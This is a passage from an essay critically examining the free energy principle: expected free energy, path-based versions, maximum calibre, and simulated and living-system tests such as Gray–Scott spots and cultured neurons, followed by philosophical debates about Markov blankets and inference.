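| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Expected free energy | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Probability of the path | 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The first animal looks curious because it chooses the informative option twice as often as the other, when both have the same expected cost. The second animal stays in the dark four times out of five, even though the light is just as informative, and its behaviour fits the formula equally well. An informative action spreads its probability over more sensations, which makes each of them less probable and raises the expected cost by exactly the information gained. The formula therefore holds for any conservative particle, whether or not it is curious.

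Friston and colleagues also write expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity. Risk measures how far the external paths that accompany α depart from the usual ones, and ambiguity is the average surprisal of the sensations given the external path. They suggest that paths into dark rooms should be very improbable because dark rooms are ambiguous, though they add that risk limits this tendency. In the example, risk is zero for both actions because neither affects where the food is. For the animal that prefers the dark, ambiguity is 0.22 in the dark and 1.61 in the light, so staying in the dark has the lower expected free energy.

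A modeller can use the formula to make predictions by specifying the preferred sensations in advance and then calculating the actions. In a simulation that Friston and colleagues describe, an agent looks at parts of a picture and has to decide whether it shows an upright, an inverted or a rotated face. With its preferences suppressed, the agent chooses each of eight eye movements for the information it should provide, and tends not to look back at the place it has just left. The simulation shows that the information term can generate plausible eye movements, but not that the term follows from being a particle.

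*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* concedes that with noise-free sensations the information gain reduces to the entropy of the sensations, and may therefore seem trivial. To avoid this, it proposes counting sensory noise among the external states. But then a screen of random static becomes highly informative, since a thousand independent black or white dots carry 693 nats of information about the external states.

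### Strange particles

A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states do not influence its internal states directly. Its internal path depends only on its sensory path, so its own actions, like external events, are hidden causes of its sensations. The variational density then covers external and active paths jointly, and the internal path minimises the "generalised" free energy of this density.

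To an observer, a fish appears to search for food. Friston and his co-authors describe the fish as believing that it is carried through the water in a way that happens to bring food to its mouth. Its internal states predict the sensations of that motion, and its muscles produce those sensations. Friston and his co-authors suggest that this arrangement may be suited to describing sentient behaviour.

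The definition of a strange particle contains a tension. The particle is conservative, so its sensory path and starting state determine its active path, and the belief about past action is certain. Uncertainty about action can arise only for the future, where the sensations are still unknown. Friston and his co-authors therefore extend the paths into the future, but deliberately leave open how far. Depending on that choice, the same formalism describes a reflex or long-term planning.

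### Short times, small noise and the question of persistence

The equations in generalised coordinates ignore the curvature of the flow. They are exact for linear flows and otherwise hold only over short times. For f(x) = −x³ starting at x = 1, the approximation puts the noise-free path at 0.914 after 0.1 units of time, against a true value of 0.913. After one unit it gives 0.68 instead of 0.58. After ten units it has levelled off at 0.67, while the true path has reached 0.22 and is still falling. A single list of derivatives therefore cannot represent a long path, though a simulation can avoid this error by recalculating the slope as it goes along.

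Without a steady state, a path of least action can lead away from the centre. If the flow is f(x) = +x, the path of least action from 1 reaches 2.72 after one unit of time. A state with this flow has the same path entropy as one that returns to the centre with equally large fluctuations. A dissolving sugar cube follows its most probable path just as a living cell does, as long as its noise is small and a partition holds while it lasts. The path version can therefore describe growth, ageing and death, which the steady-state version could not, but minimising action is no longer connected to staying alive.

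Some statements of the principle restore the connection by assumption. *An approach to non-equilibrium statistical physics using variational Bayesian inference* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2024) applies the principle to beliefs about states or trajectories, but only for an object that has a Markov blanket and a pullback attractor, a set of states that the object settles into wherever it starts. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* makes no such assumption, so the two versions cover different things.

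### Maximum entropy and maximum calibre

The physicist Edwin Jaynes extended his maximum entropy principle from states to paths. Under the extended principle, called maximum calibre, one chooses the distribution over paths that has the greatest entropy among those that agree with the measurements. Suppose we know only that a receptor switches ten times on average in a hundred readings. Maximum calibre then gives a switching probability of 0.1 at every reading, and each switch adds ln 9 = 2.20 to the action of a path.

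The path of least action is then the one without any switches. It is more probable than any other single path, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 runs, because the many paths with about ten switches are together far more probable. When fluctuations are this large, the most probable path is a poor guide to typical behaviour.

The Langevin equation also follows from maximum calibre. If measurements fix the average squared random displacement in each step, (Δx − f dt)², at 2Γdt, the distribution with the greatest path entropy is the one with the Onsager–Machlup action. The flow f and the size of the fluctuations, set by Γ, enter as constraints.

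Several authors claim that the free energy principle and constrained entropy maximisation are dual descriptions of the same thing. Ramstead and colleagues explain in *On Bayesian Mechanics* that the free energy principle takes the point of view of a thing that models its environment, while maximum entropy takes the point of view of an outside observer who models the thing. The two agree in mathematical form for steady states, although the constraint as stated does not single out the posterior.

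Beck and Ramstead extend the idea to paths. They maximise the path entropy subject to constraints on the statistics of the blanket's history, and identify minimising the resulting function with the free energy principle. They present this as an alternative derivation of the principle. It gives their definition of object types a natural role, because the constraints are the same blanket statistics that define a type. But maximising an entropy under any constraints produces an energy minus an entropy, and here the energy comes from the observer's choice of what to measure. Interpreting the internal path as a belief about the outside still requires the labelling that the lemma assumes.

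*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) is more cautious about how far the duality extends. It uses maximum calibre to connect the free energy principle with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness based on how far a system's parts constrain one another's past and future. It defines information as the amount by which a system's path entropy falls short of the maximum. Kearney says the duality extends to maximum calibre only "in certain cases", such as idealised equilibrium systems and systems where maximising path entropy over long times amounts to maximising the entropy of states. These are close to the cases where the steady-state version already applies. Kearney leaves a fuller reconciliation to future work.

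*Lattice Field Theory for a network of real neurons* (Franchini and Bardella, 2026) applies the mathematics to brain recordings. An established maximum entropy model fits the correlations between neurons, but only for activity whose statistics do not change over time. Franchini and Bardella add time by treating the same neuron at different moments as different neurons, and they give every possible history of the network an action. For any trial distribution over histories, the average action minus a multiple of the entropy is an upper bound on a quantity that is too hard to calculate, just as F is an upper bound on surprisal. When that multiple, which measures the noise, goes to zero, only the path of least action remains.

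A model that allowed every neuron at every moment to interact with every other would need about 92 million couplings for 96 recording channels and 100 time steps. Franchini and Bardella reduce this to about 19,000 by assuming that different neurons interact only at the same moment and that these interactions stay constant. They acknowledge that their recordings so far do not substantially test the time-dependent part of the model. They also call the model another version of the free energy principle. It shares the variational bound and the least-action limit, but its trial distribution describes the network's own activity, so nothing in the model serves as a belief about the outside world.

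## Simulated and living systems put to the test

Most of the counterexamples so far are small linear systems with exact solutions. Researchers have also looked for a Markov blanket, internal states that track something outside, or both in larger systems: simulated particles, chaotic equations, a chemical model whose spots reproduce, and rat neurons in a dish.

### Friston's primordial soup

Friston ended the 2013 paper with a simulation meant to show that blankets and inference emerge in an arbitrary collection of interacting particles. Each of its 128 particles moves in a plane and has three chemical variables that follow the chaotic Lorenz equations. Particles less than one unit apart affect one another's chemistry. They repel each other strongly at short range and attract each other weakly if their chemistry is in step, while another force pulls all the particles towards the centre. Friston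 made a random third of the particles "closed", meaning they cannot influence the chemistry of the others.

Friston ran the simulation for 2,048 seconds of simulated time, then listed which particles had come within range of each other during the last 256 seconds. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states and used Pearl's rule to find their Markov blanket. The internal particles lay close together, with active particles around them and sensory particles further out. This arrangement resembles a cell with a cytoskeleton under its membrane.

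The resemblance is weak evidence. Particles interact only at short range, so the blanket of a tight cluster has to lie around it, and Friston did not measure whether inside and outside were independent given the blanket. He notes that no run produced a closed internal particle, but the score that picks the internal particles tends to exclude closed ones. It depends mostly on how many others a particle influences and how many targets it shares with its neighbours, and a closed particle influences none.

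To test whether the internal states tracked the external ones, Friston summarised the internal chemistry over the last 512 seconds as 32 patterns and measured how well a mixture of them predicted the movement of each of the 82 external particles. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five particles scored higher than any in the control. Friston gives the probability of this by chance as 0.00052, but that is the probability of more than five such cases in 82 independent trials. The probability of five or more is 0.0034, which is still small, but the trials are not independent because the particles affect one another's movement.

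The patterns also included internal activity from up to 16 seconds after each movement, so some of the apparent prediction could be a reaction to the movement. Friston reports that the internal fluctuations seemed to begin before the largest external movement. At most, the test shows that the internal particles and a few external ones are statistically dependent, as one would expect among interacting particles. Friston did not calculate a belief about the external states, or that belief's free energy, for the soup.

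In a last set of runs, Friston blocked the chemical influence of the active, sensory or internal particles. The cluster fell apart within 512 seconds each time, whereas it stayed together without the intervention. He interprets this as self-maintenance. However, the intervention makes particles closed, and closed particles already move to the edge of the undisturbed soup. The runs show that chemistry holds the cluster together, but this already follows from the equations of motion, in which attraction depends on chemistry.

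Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020), in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, simulated cells that assemble into larger units, each with its own blanket. Because they built the descent on free energy into the cells' dynamics, the simulation shows what such a descent can produce, but it can't show that systems with blankets descend free energy.

### Two coupled chaotic systems

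The soup's blanket came from a list of what influences what. In their 2021 paper on stochastic chaos, Friston and colleagues tried to derive one from equations of motion instead. They linked two Lorenz systems through their first variables, so that each system responds to the difference between those variables. They then fitted a noisy system with a Gaussian steady state to the flow of these equations, and looked for zeros in the Hessian of its surprisal.

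In the fitted system, the third variable of each Lorenz system is independent of everything else at any one moment. The other four form a chain:

| Variable | Role |
|---|---|
| Second variable of the first system | external |
| First variable of the first system | sensory |
| First variable of the second system | active |
| Second variable of the second system | internal |

The two ends of the chain are strongly correlated, but independent given the middle. The synchronisation map is a straight line, so the expected external state is a fixed multiple of the expected internal state. A system with chaotic flow can therefore have both a blanket and a synchronisation map.

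The later simulation of the coupled equations showed that this blanket belongs to the fitted system, not to the Lorenz systems themselves. Friston and colleagues also fitted a more flexible system to a single Lorenz system. It matched the flow better, but its Hessian varied from place to place, so a zero entry at one point no longer guaranteed independence.

The difference matters because the paper suggests using the covariances in a long recording to find blankets in real chaotic systems. Covariances capture only linear dependence. Conditional mutual information, the measure used in the later simulation, captures dependence of any form:

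MI(μ; η | b) = E[ln p(μ, η | b) − ln p(μ | b) − ln p(η | b)]

The average runs over all three variables.

### Self-replicating spots

The physicist John Pearson used this measure in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026). In the Gray–Scott model, two chemicals diffuse and react. A substrate flows in everywhere, and an activator converts it into more activator and gradually decays. With suitable rates, the activator gathers into spots that grow, stretch and divide. Crowded spots compete for substrate, and some die. Because the spots persist, exchange material with their surroundings and reproduce, they are good candidates for things with Markov blankets.

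Pearson simulated the model on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, where a spot has a radius of about 20 grid points. The inside variable was the average activator concentration in a spot's core, and the outside variable was the average in a ring just beyond its edge. The candidate blanket was the flux, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the edge. One long run supplied 96,315 observations of spots, and 2,500 shorter runs supplied about 1.4 million more.

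Two preliminary checks gave mixed results. Spots move only about 3 per cent of their radius in the time the chemistry takes to relax, so their boundaries are fairly stable, but the flux changes at least as fast as the concentration outside. Substrate flowed into every spot and activator flowed out, which could suggest separate sensory and active channels. Pearson gives this little weight because a spot is by definition a region with much activator and little substrate.

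The main test was whether the inside and outside of a spot are conditionally independent given the flux. Their correlation is −0.24, so spots with a richer core tend to have less activator around them. After Pearson removed the part that a linear function of the flux could explain, the correlation was −0.19. The shared variance (the square of the correlation) fell by 38 per cent, and by 38 to 40 per cent in the shorter runs. A Markov blanket would have removed nearly all of it.

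Conditional mutual information gave a worse result for the flux.

| Given | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.075 | |
| flux of both chemicals | 0.130 | up 73% |
| concentrations at the edge | 0.061 | down 19% |

Two normally distributed variables with a correlation of −0.24 would share only 0.030 nats, so correlation misses more than half of the dependence between inside and outside. To check that the 0.130 nats was not an artefact, Pearson shuffled the outside values among spots with similar fluxes, which destroys any dependence that remains once the flux is known. The measured value was more than 20 standard deviations above the shuffled ones.

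### Why flux makes the dependence larger

The flux, like the spinal neurons in the knee-jerk network, is a collider, because it is a common effect of the concentrations on both sides of the edge.

For example, suppose the concentration on each side is high or low with equal probability, independently of the other, and the flux is the difference between them. If the flux is zero, the two concentrations are equal, so learning one gives ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information about the other. If the flux is not zero, it already determines both concentrations, so learning one adds no information. The flux is zero half the time, so the conditional mutual information is 0.35 nats, even though the concentrations are independent when the flux is unknown.

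Pearson tested this explanation by using the concentrations at the edge instead, which are a state of the boundary rather than a difference across it. This reduced the dependence by only a fifth, as the table shows. The dependence also rose within 17 of 20 groups of spots with similar flux, and a second method of outlining spots gave the same rise overall.

The flux also fails as a blanket under the free energy principle, because a particular partition has no place for a variable that both sides influence directly. A better candidate would be two adjacent rings of grid points around a spot. If each point exchanges chemicals only with its neighbours, the outside directly affects only the outer ring and the inside only the inner one, so the outer ring would be sensory and the inner ring active. According to the theory, the histories of the inside and outside should be independent given the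 history of every point in both rings, whereas Pearson's boundary variables reduce the edge to two numbers at a single moment.

Pearson acknowledges several of these limits. Averaging the inside and the outside can only hide dependence, so the values for a given blanket variable are lower bounds on it. Averaging the blanket variable could overstate the dependence, because a more detailed description of the edge might screen better. The model also has no noise, whereas the principle assumes random fluctuations. Without noise, the starting state determines everything that follows, so independence of histories holds trivially and only independence at a single instant can be tested. The simulations cover one set of reaction rates in one model.

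### A band around anything

Pearson then asked how much of a spot's surroundings one has to know before its inside gives no further information about what lies beyond. He conditioned on the flux and six averages describing a band around the spot, then measured the remaining dependence between the core and a ring outside the band. As a control, he repeated this for disks of the same size where there was no spot.

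| Width of band (in spot radii) | Spots (nats) | Empty disks (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flux only) | 0.173 | 0.217 |
| 0.4 | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.032 | −0.008 |
| 1.1 | 0.000 | −0.006 |

(The negative values are estimation error. The first value for spots differs from 0.130 because the outside ring is in a slightly different place.)

A band about one radius thick screens the spot almost perfectly. This agrees with Ramstead and colleagues, who replied that large, sparsely coupled systems have approximate blankets, and with Aguilera and colleagues, who found that an interface between inside and outside does not generally provide one. But a thinner band is enough to screen an empty disk. Diffusion spreads influence only gradually, so a thick enough layer separates any region from whatever lies beyond it. If approximate blankets surround every patch of the medium, having one doesn't distinguish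 a spot from the space between spots.

### A free energy that nothing computes

Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. The hidden cause was the concentration outside, and the observation was the flux. The belief q was a bell curve over the outside concentration, with a mean that depended linearly on the concentration inside. Pearson estimated the prior and the likelihood from the whole population of spots.

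The calculated F rises as a spot approaches division and falls afterwards. The median divergence of q from the posterior was only 0.010 nats, so F is almost exactly the surprisal of the flux, and the two have a correlation of 1.000 over the life cycle. A much simpler measure, the distance of a spot's profile from the average profile, follows nearly the same curve.

The small divergence does not show that the spots infer their surroundings well. On average, the belief moves only 0.028 nats from the prior, about as much as the weak correlation between inside and outside allows. The flux is also a poor linear predictor of the outside, so the belief and the posterior both stay near the prior, and a belief that ignored the spot's interior would do almost as well.

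The model's equations do not contain the inside average, the outside average or the flux as variables, so nothing in the dynamics computes F. F rises and falls for a chemical reason, because the substrate flowing into a spot must match what the reaction consumes minus what is supplied directly. Pearson concludes that a well-behaved free energy is not evidence of inference, since one can calculate it the same way whether or not the system infers anything.

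### What the detection algorithm found

Pearson outlined the spots first and then tested their boundaries. Beck and Ramstead instead let their algorithm place the boundaries by searching for the simplest large-scale description with blanket structure. They ran it at least ten times on each of four simulated systems and reported the run with the lowest free energy. The table gives the best or most common result for three of the systems.

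| System | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle (five hanging balls) | the moving balls | balls at the moment of collision | the nearly still balls |
| Burning fuse | the flame | the front and back of the burning zone | burned and unburned fuse |
| Lorenz attractor | one lobe of the trajectory | the passage between lobes | the other lobe |

The flame is the most convincing case. The algorithm followed it along the fuse, and the object it identified disappeared when the flame went out. An older method, which assigns each part a fixed role according to the forces it exerts, found one object in the cradle, centred on the middle ball however the balls moved.

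The other results are harder to interpret. In another common solution for the cradle, the still balls were the boundary between the moving balls on the left and those on the right. In some runs with the fuse, the burned part was the object. Beck and Ramstead prefer the solutions with the lowest free energy and note that they match human intuition. Matching intuition is a reasonable check for a flame, but it doesn't show which division of a cradle is right.

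The Lorenz result stretches the idea of a blanket, because there is only one moving point, which the algorithm labels "object" at some times and "environment" at others. The two never exist together, so the boundary separates periods of time rather than two things that could influence each other. Similarly, in the fourth test, a simulation called Particle Lenia in which particles form a cell-like body with a nucleus and a membrane, the algorithm labels some successive stages of the same part as different objects. It used five of the 11 objects the model allowed: a disordered state, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus.

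These tests show that a description with blankets can divide a system usefully, and for the flame it does so without anyone specifying where the flame is. They cannot show that the systems have blankets, because the model assumes blanket structure.

### Neurons in a dish

Researchers experimenting on living tissue looked for inference and learning instead of Markov blankets. Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo (2015), in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, grew cortical cells from rat embryos in a dish with electrodes in its floor. A computer switched two hidden sources on or off at random every second. Each of 16 electrodes copied source 1 with probability 0.75 and source 2 otherwise, and another 16 did the reverse. An electrode delivered a pulse whenever the source it copied was on.

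The neurons received only these mixed pulses. Over 100 sessions, some became more responsive to source 1 and others to source 2. *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) compared the recorded responses with those of a simulated ideal Bayesian observer.

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, went further and predicted how the neurons would learn. They described the two groups of neurons with a simple network equation that makes each group's response depend on a weighted sum of the pulses and a firing threshold. Integrating that equation gives a function that the responses descend. Apart from terms that become negligible over many trials, this function has the same form as the free energy of a model with two hidden sources and an unknown mixture, so each part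 of the network can also be interpreted as part of that model.

| In the network | In the generative model |
|---|---|
| response of a group | belief that its source is on |
| connection strengths | belief about how the sources mix |
| firing threshold | prior probability that the source is on |

If the connections descend the same function, the resulting learning rule strengthens a connection when a pulse and a response coincide, and includes a second term that keeps the connection from growing without limit. Isomura and colleagues used sessions 1 to 10 to estimate the thresholds and initial strengths, then ran the equations forward for sessions 11 to 100 without using the responses recorded in those sessions. The error in the connection strengths stayed below 4 per cent, and the equations predicted more than 80 per cent of the responses in session 100.

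### How hard the forecast was

The forecast was a real test, since a wrong learning rule could have led the strengths somewhere else. But it was less demanding than it appears from the numbers. Most of the control recordings came from the 2015 experiment, so the researchers predicted later sessions from earlier ones in existing data. They also assigned electrodes to the source-1 and source-2 groups by their average responses over all 100 sessions, so the groups' eventual preferences had influenced the selection before the forecast began. Every session repeated the same 256 stimuli, so the network had already responded to each pattern in the first ten sessions.

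The 4 per cent error also needs a comparison. Isomura and colleagues estimated each synaptic strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, from how often a pulse accompanied a response, rather than measuring synapses directly. A culture that had learned nothing would have strengths of about 0.5. A forecast that all strengths stay at 0.5 would have an error of 24 per cent for a culture that learned perfectly, but only about 3 per cent for one whose strengths moved a third of the way there. So a small error is impressive only if the cultures learned a great deal. The strong correlation between predicted and estimated strengths is better evidence, because a constant forecast could not produce it.

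A separate test used bicuculline, which makes the neurons more excitable by blocking inhibitory signals, and diazepam, which makes them less excitable. In the model, higher excitability corresponds to a prior that is too high (0.8 when the true probability is 0.5), and lower excitability to one that is too low (0.2). Both drugs impaired the development of selective responses, as did both wrong priors in the simulation. The agreement is qualitative, and other models could also predict that too much or too little excitation disrupts learning.

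### The principle or one model

If the forecast had failed, the researchers would have had to reject the network equation, the learning rule or the division into two groups. The free energy principle would have been unaffected, because the match between the network's function and free energy is a mathematical result about every network of this kind. Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a match is not enough to validate the principle, because the principle can arguably describe any data. They rely on prediction instead, and in one place say their result validates "this application of the free-energy principle", which is more accurate than the paper's title.

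The principle did contribute the testable assumption that responses and connections descend the same function, which links the learning rule to the response equation. However, a neuroscientist could make the same forecast from that assumption without mentioning beliefs. The experiment also left much of the general theory untested. The neurons could not change the pulses they received, so there was no action, and nobody tested for a Markov blanket or a steady state. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025), a review, calls the study "the most direct evidence yet" of predictive processing in such cultures. The study is good evidence that one model of learning works in these cultures, but weaker evidence that they hold beliefs.

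### A repetition with more electrodes

Another group at the University of Tokyo has since repeated the two-source experiment. In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025) describe 27 experiments on 12 cultures, recorded from up to 1,024 electrodes at once instead of 64. The neurons again became selective for the hidden sources. Free energy, calculated with the same kind of network model, fell over the 100 sessions. Complexity and accuracy both rose, but accuracy rose more.

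The results of Mayama and colleagues support the finding that cultures learn to separate the sources and that the calculated free energy falls as they learn. They did not repeat the forecast, because they calculated free energy from the responses recorded in each session.

They also tested an idea about consciousness, that integrated information should increase as free energy falls. Their approximate measure of integrated information rose early and then declined. Across sessions, its correlation with free energy was positive on average (0.36) but varied widely between experiments, while its correlation with complexity was 0.89. But complexity also correlated with the spread of the neurons' responses (0.78), so a culture with more varied responses tends to score higher on complexity. The close relation between complexity and integrated information may therefore reflect the variety of the responses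 and need not involve beliefs.

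## What kind of claim the principle makes

People use "free energy principle" for several statements that need different kinds of support. A mathematician can check a derivation, but only measurements can show whether a cell meets the derivation's assumptions, and no calculation can settle whether the result should be called "inference". Many disputes about the principle persist because the two sides are arguing about different statements.

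| Statement | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A system that meets certain conditions also minimises a free energy | mathematics | an error in the proof, or a counterexample |
| Cells, brains or societies meet those conditions | application | measurements of what influences what |
| This animal behaves as this generative model predicts | application | a rival model that predicts better |
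| A system that fits the description is inferring something | words | an agreed definition of inference that the system fails |

### Hamilton's principle and Noether's theorem

Friston and colleagues defend the principle as mathematics, which no observation could refute. They allow that it may be falsifiable to the extent that its postulates refer to a specific class of real phenomena. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats both points. A mathematical claim can still be wrong, as the counterexample to the 2013 lemma showed.

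The comparison with Hamilton's principle is looser than it looks. Millidge and colleagues point out that least action, as physicists use it, includes the empirical claim that the equations of motion of real physical systems can be derived from an action. Some dynamical systems have no such derivation, and if most physical systems had been like that, least action would have become a mathematical curiosity. Millidge and colleagues think the free energy principle is closer to Noether's theorem, and Friston and colleagues now say in a footnote that this may be the better analogy.

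According to the free energy principle, a system that has a certain partition can be described in terms of free energy. Biologists still have to find out which things have the partition. The principle is conditional in the same way as Emmy Noether's theorem, which shows that each continuous symmetry of a system's action comes with a conserved quantity. For example, if the laws governing a system don't change over time, its energy is conserved, but the theorem doesn't show that any real system has such laws.

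Noether's theorem connects quantities that physicists can measure separately. When energy seemed to go missing in radioactive beta decay, Wolfgang Pauli trusted the conservation law and in 1930 proposed an undetected particle, later called the neutrino. In the steady-state version of the free energy principle, by contrast, an observer reads the belief q off the system's own statistics, so no such discrepancy can arise. One becomes possible only when a modeller fixes the generative model in advance, as Isomura and colleagues did to forecast how cultured neurons would learn.

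Ramstead and colleagues make a similar distinction in *On Bayesian Mechanics*. A principle, they say, is mathematical reasoning that scientists can use to derive equations of motion, and those equations become an empirical theory only when someone ties their terms to measurements. They add that scientists mostly use experiments to weigh the evidence for models and seldom refute one outright. This is a fair account of how scientists could use the principle, but it means that a model's success is mainly evidence for that model rather than for the principle.

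### What "as if" commits anyone to

The literature often says that systems behave "as if" they were inferring the causes of their sensations. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues in *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that a brain counts as performing probabilistic inference only under an idealisation. Friston replies that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence. He says an astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity without any approximation at the astronomer's scale, although someone landing there needs to know about the craters. Likewise, he argues, the dynamics of large populations of neurons are exactly an inference process.

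The moon is a less clear-cut case, because laser measurements of its distance are precise enough to show how its uneven shape affects its orbit. How good a description is at a given scale is an empirical question. For the brain, the equivalence is exact only if neural populations meet the principle's conditions, and Friston's essay contains no measurement showing that they do. Neuroscientists could in principle settle this part of the dispute by estimating how far real populations depart from those conditions.

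Meeting the principle's conditions doesn't settle whether a system really infers anything, and the principle's defenders have answered that question in different ways. Ramstead and colleagues (2024) call inference a "useful explanatory fiction" that the object itself may or may not entertain. *On Bayesian Mechanics*, written by the same three people and others, says there is no meaningful way to tell actual inference from the appearance of it without breaking the blanket. That may be true for an observer who can see only the blanket states, but neuroscientists can access internal states directly with an electrode in the cortex.

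Looking inside the organism would help only if the two sides had agreed on what to look for. Suppose the water temperature varies around its average with a variance of 1, and a fish's receptor measures it with an error variance of 0.25. The best estimate of the temperature's departure from average is 0.8 times the measured departure, and the fish's internal state equals that estimate. Then dirt on the receptor raises the error variance to 1, and the best factor falls to 0.5. A fish that learns the new factor has a mean squared error of 0.5, while a fish that keeps using 0.8 has an error of 0.68.

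By most people's standards, the first fish is better at inference, but an observer who uses the synchronisation map sees no difference. Once the second fish has settled into its new steady state, the map multiplies its internal state by 0.625. Since 0.625 × 0.8 is 0.5, the best estimate, the observer has made the correction that the fish failed to make. If both sides fixed the map before the dirt arrived, the word "inference" would refer to a difference that an experiment could detect.

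### Blankets in models and blankets in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the term "Markov blanket" has two meanings. A "Pearl blanket", the original notion, is a property of a statistical model. A "Friston blanket" is a boundary in the world, such as the edge of an organism. They link Pearl blankets to research on inference with a model, in which a scientist or an organism uses a model to infer something. They link Friston blankets to research on inference within a model, in which the organism is itself part of a network and the blanket marks where it ends.

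They complain that writers shift from one to the other. They quote Ramstead and others, who wrote in 2019 that their method amounts to "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries". A disagreement between two philosophers shows the problem with this. Jakob Hohwy argues that the mind lies inside the blanket, because everything beyond it has to be inferred. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that the blankets of biological agents are neither unique nor stationary, and that they support the view that minds extend into the body and its surroundings. Both accept the formalism, so their disagreement must come from something else.

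Bruineberg and colleagues consider three ways to justify reading boundaries off a model. A literalist says that the world simply is a network of nested blankets, a metaphysical position that is assumed rather than derived. A realist says that blankets in the model represent real boundaries, and so needs a reason to prefer one network over another. The usual method of choosing, Bayesian model selection, depends on the data, and brain scans and single-cell recordings will support different networks. Counting only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy does not help either, since one of the critics, Manuel Baltieri, had already shown with others that a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine's speed, fits that description. An instrumentalist says only that blankets are useful for modelling, which is harmless but does not establish where organisms or minds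 end.

They conclude that a Markov blanket either has no philosophical consequences or has them mainly because of further premises. Wanja Wiese objects, in a commentary published with their paper, that most philosophical uses of the principle rely instead on interpreting internal states as probability distributions. Wiese adds that many theories of mind assume a boundary between a system and its environment without deriving it. This is a reasonable defence of the philosophers, but it means giving up the claim that the mathematics finds the boundary.

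The critics' case is weaker against the influence pattern. "The interior affects the surroundings only through the membrane" is a causal claim, and biologists can already use a voltage clamp to hold a membrane's voltage fixed while they watch what else changes. With enough control over the membrane, they could alter the interior and see whether the surroundings respond. The answer depends on which variables they measure, but it isn't arbitrary once they have chosen them. Experiments cannot determine which of several correct partitions is *the* boundary, because that depends on what someone wants to explain. The lining of the lungs matters for gas exchange, and the skin matters for touch.

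### The Markov blanket trick

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Markov Blanket Trick*, argue that the principle is just a way of using Markov blankets to extend Bayesian inference to every domain. On this view, the inferential description follows automatically, and we learn nothing from it about the thing described.

*Laying down a forking path*, by Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, quotes the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who raised an earlier version of this worry. In 1962 Ashby suggested letting a large system with fixed laws run until it settles into a small fraction of its possible states, then dividing what remains into two parts and calling one "organism" and the other "environment". The organism will be remarkably good at surviving the environment's disturbances, because everything that could not survive has already gone and the observer chose where to divide the system.

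Critics have complained both that Markov blankets are rare and that they are everywhere, but the two complaints concern different kinds of blanket. Exact independence at a single instant is hard to satisfy, whereas in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* Pearson found approximate independence even around empty patches of the medium. The principle can therefore have strict conditions and be informative about the systems that meet them, or have loose conditions and apply almost everywhere, but its supporters sometimes claim both advantages at once.

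Ramstead replied to Raja and colleagues in *One person's modus ponens* (2022). The title alludes to a philosophers' saying that when an argument leads to a strange conclusion, one person accepts the conclusion and another rejects a premise. Ramstead calls the argument valid but says that one premise is flawed and that more recent work on the principle provides an answer. By then that work included weak blankets and the version based on paths. These help against the charge that the principle applies to too little, but they make the trick easier to perform because both loosen the conditions for drawing a blanket.

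*On Bayesian Mechanics* defends the principle's generality. Ramstead and colleagues accept that the principle covers stones and explains nothing specific to life or cognition. They regard this as an advantage, and think that a principled line between cognitive and other systems would bring back a vital force. But physicists distinguish a magnet from unmagnetised iron without supposing they obey different laws. A theory of cognition could draw its line in the same way, by identifying a kind of organisation that only some physical systems have.

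Raja and colleagues also criticise active inference, the theory of perception and action that Friston and others have built on the principle. They say that it presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. The criticism is fair when the modeller specifies how sensations relate to their causes and which sensations the agent prefers. It applies less to the cultured neurons, which became selective for the two hidden sources during the experiment, although the researchers still supplied the assumption that there were two. A simulation that started without such a structure and arrived at it would answer the criticism well.

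### Maps and territories

Some critics say that the principle confuses a model with the system it describes. They argue that a scientist may use Bayesian inference to describe a cell without the cell inferring anything, just as a meteorologist uses statistics to predict a storm without the storm doing statistics.

Ramstead and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that the principle distinguishes two maps. The generative model is the scientist's map of the whole system. The variational density is a map that the scientist attributes to part of that system, because that part's internal states track what lies outside it. A physics of beliefs is therefore deliberately about maps. They acknowledge that people who use the principle can still mistake their models for reality, as in any science.

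The reply answers the charge as long as the "as if" stays in place, but it does less to explain what makes something a map. The interior of a stone warms up on a sunny day, so its temperature tracks that of the air outside, and under the principle we could call that a map too. But unlike a road map, the stone's "map" cannot be wrong if q is exact by definition.

The paper also suggests that "estimator" might be a better term than "belief", which carries too much meaning for philosophers. Replacing "belief" with "estimator" is a useful test of any argument in this literature. "The height of the mercury is an estimator of the temperature" is true and unremarkable. Friston and colleagues write that their derivation ends in a mechanics that can be read as "a physics of sentience". It is hard to see how anyone could reach that reading from estimators alone, so the ordinary meaning of "belief"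 must be adding something that is not in the equations.

### Organisms that change their own variables

Di Paolo and colleagues write as enactivists, who hold that an organism and its world shape each other through what the organism does. Enactivism grew out of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory of autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of chemical processes that keeps regenerating itself and, in doing so, sets itself apart from its surroundings. Friston's 2013 paper connected the principle with autopoiesis, and some later writers said the principle subsumes autopoiesis.

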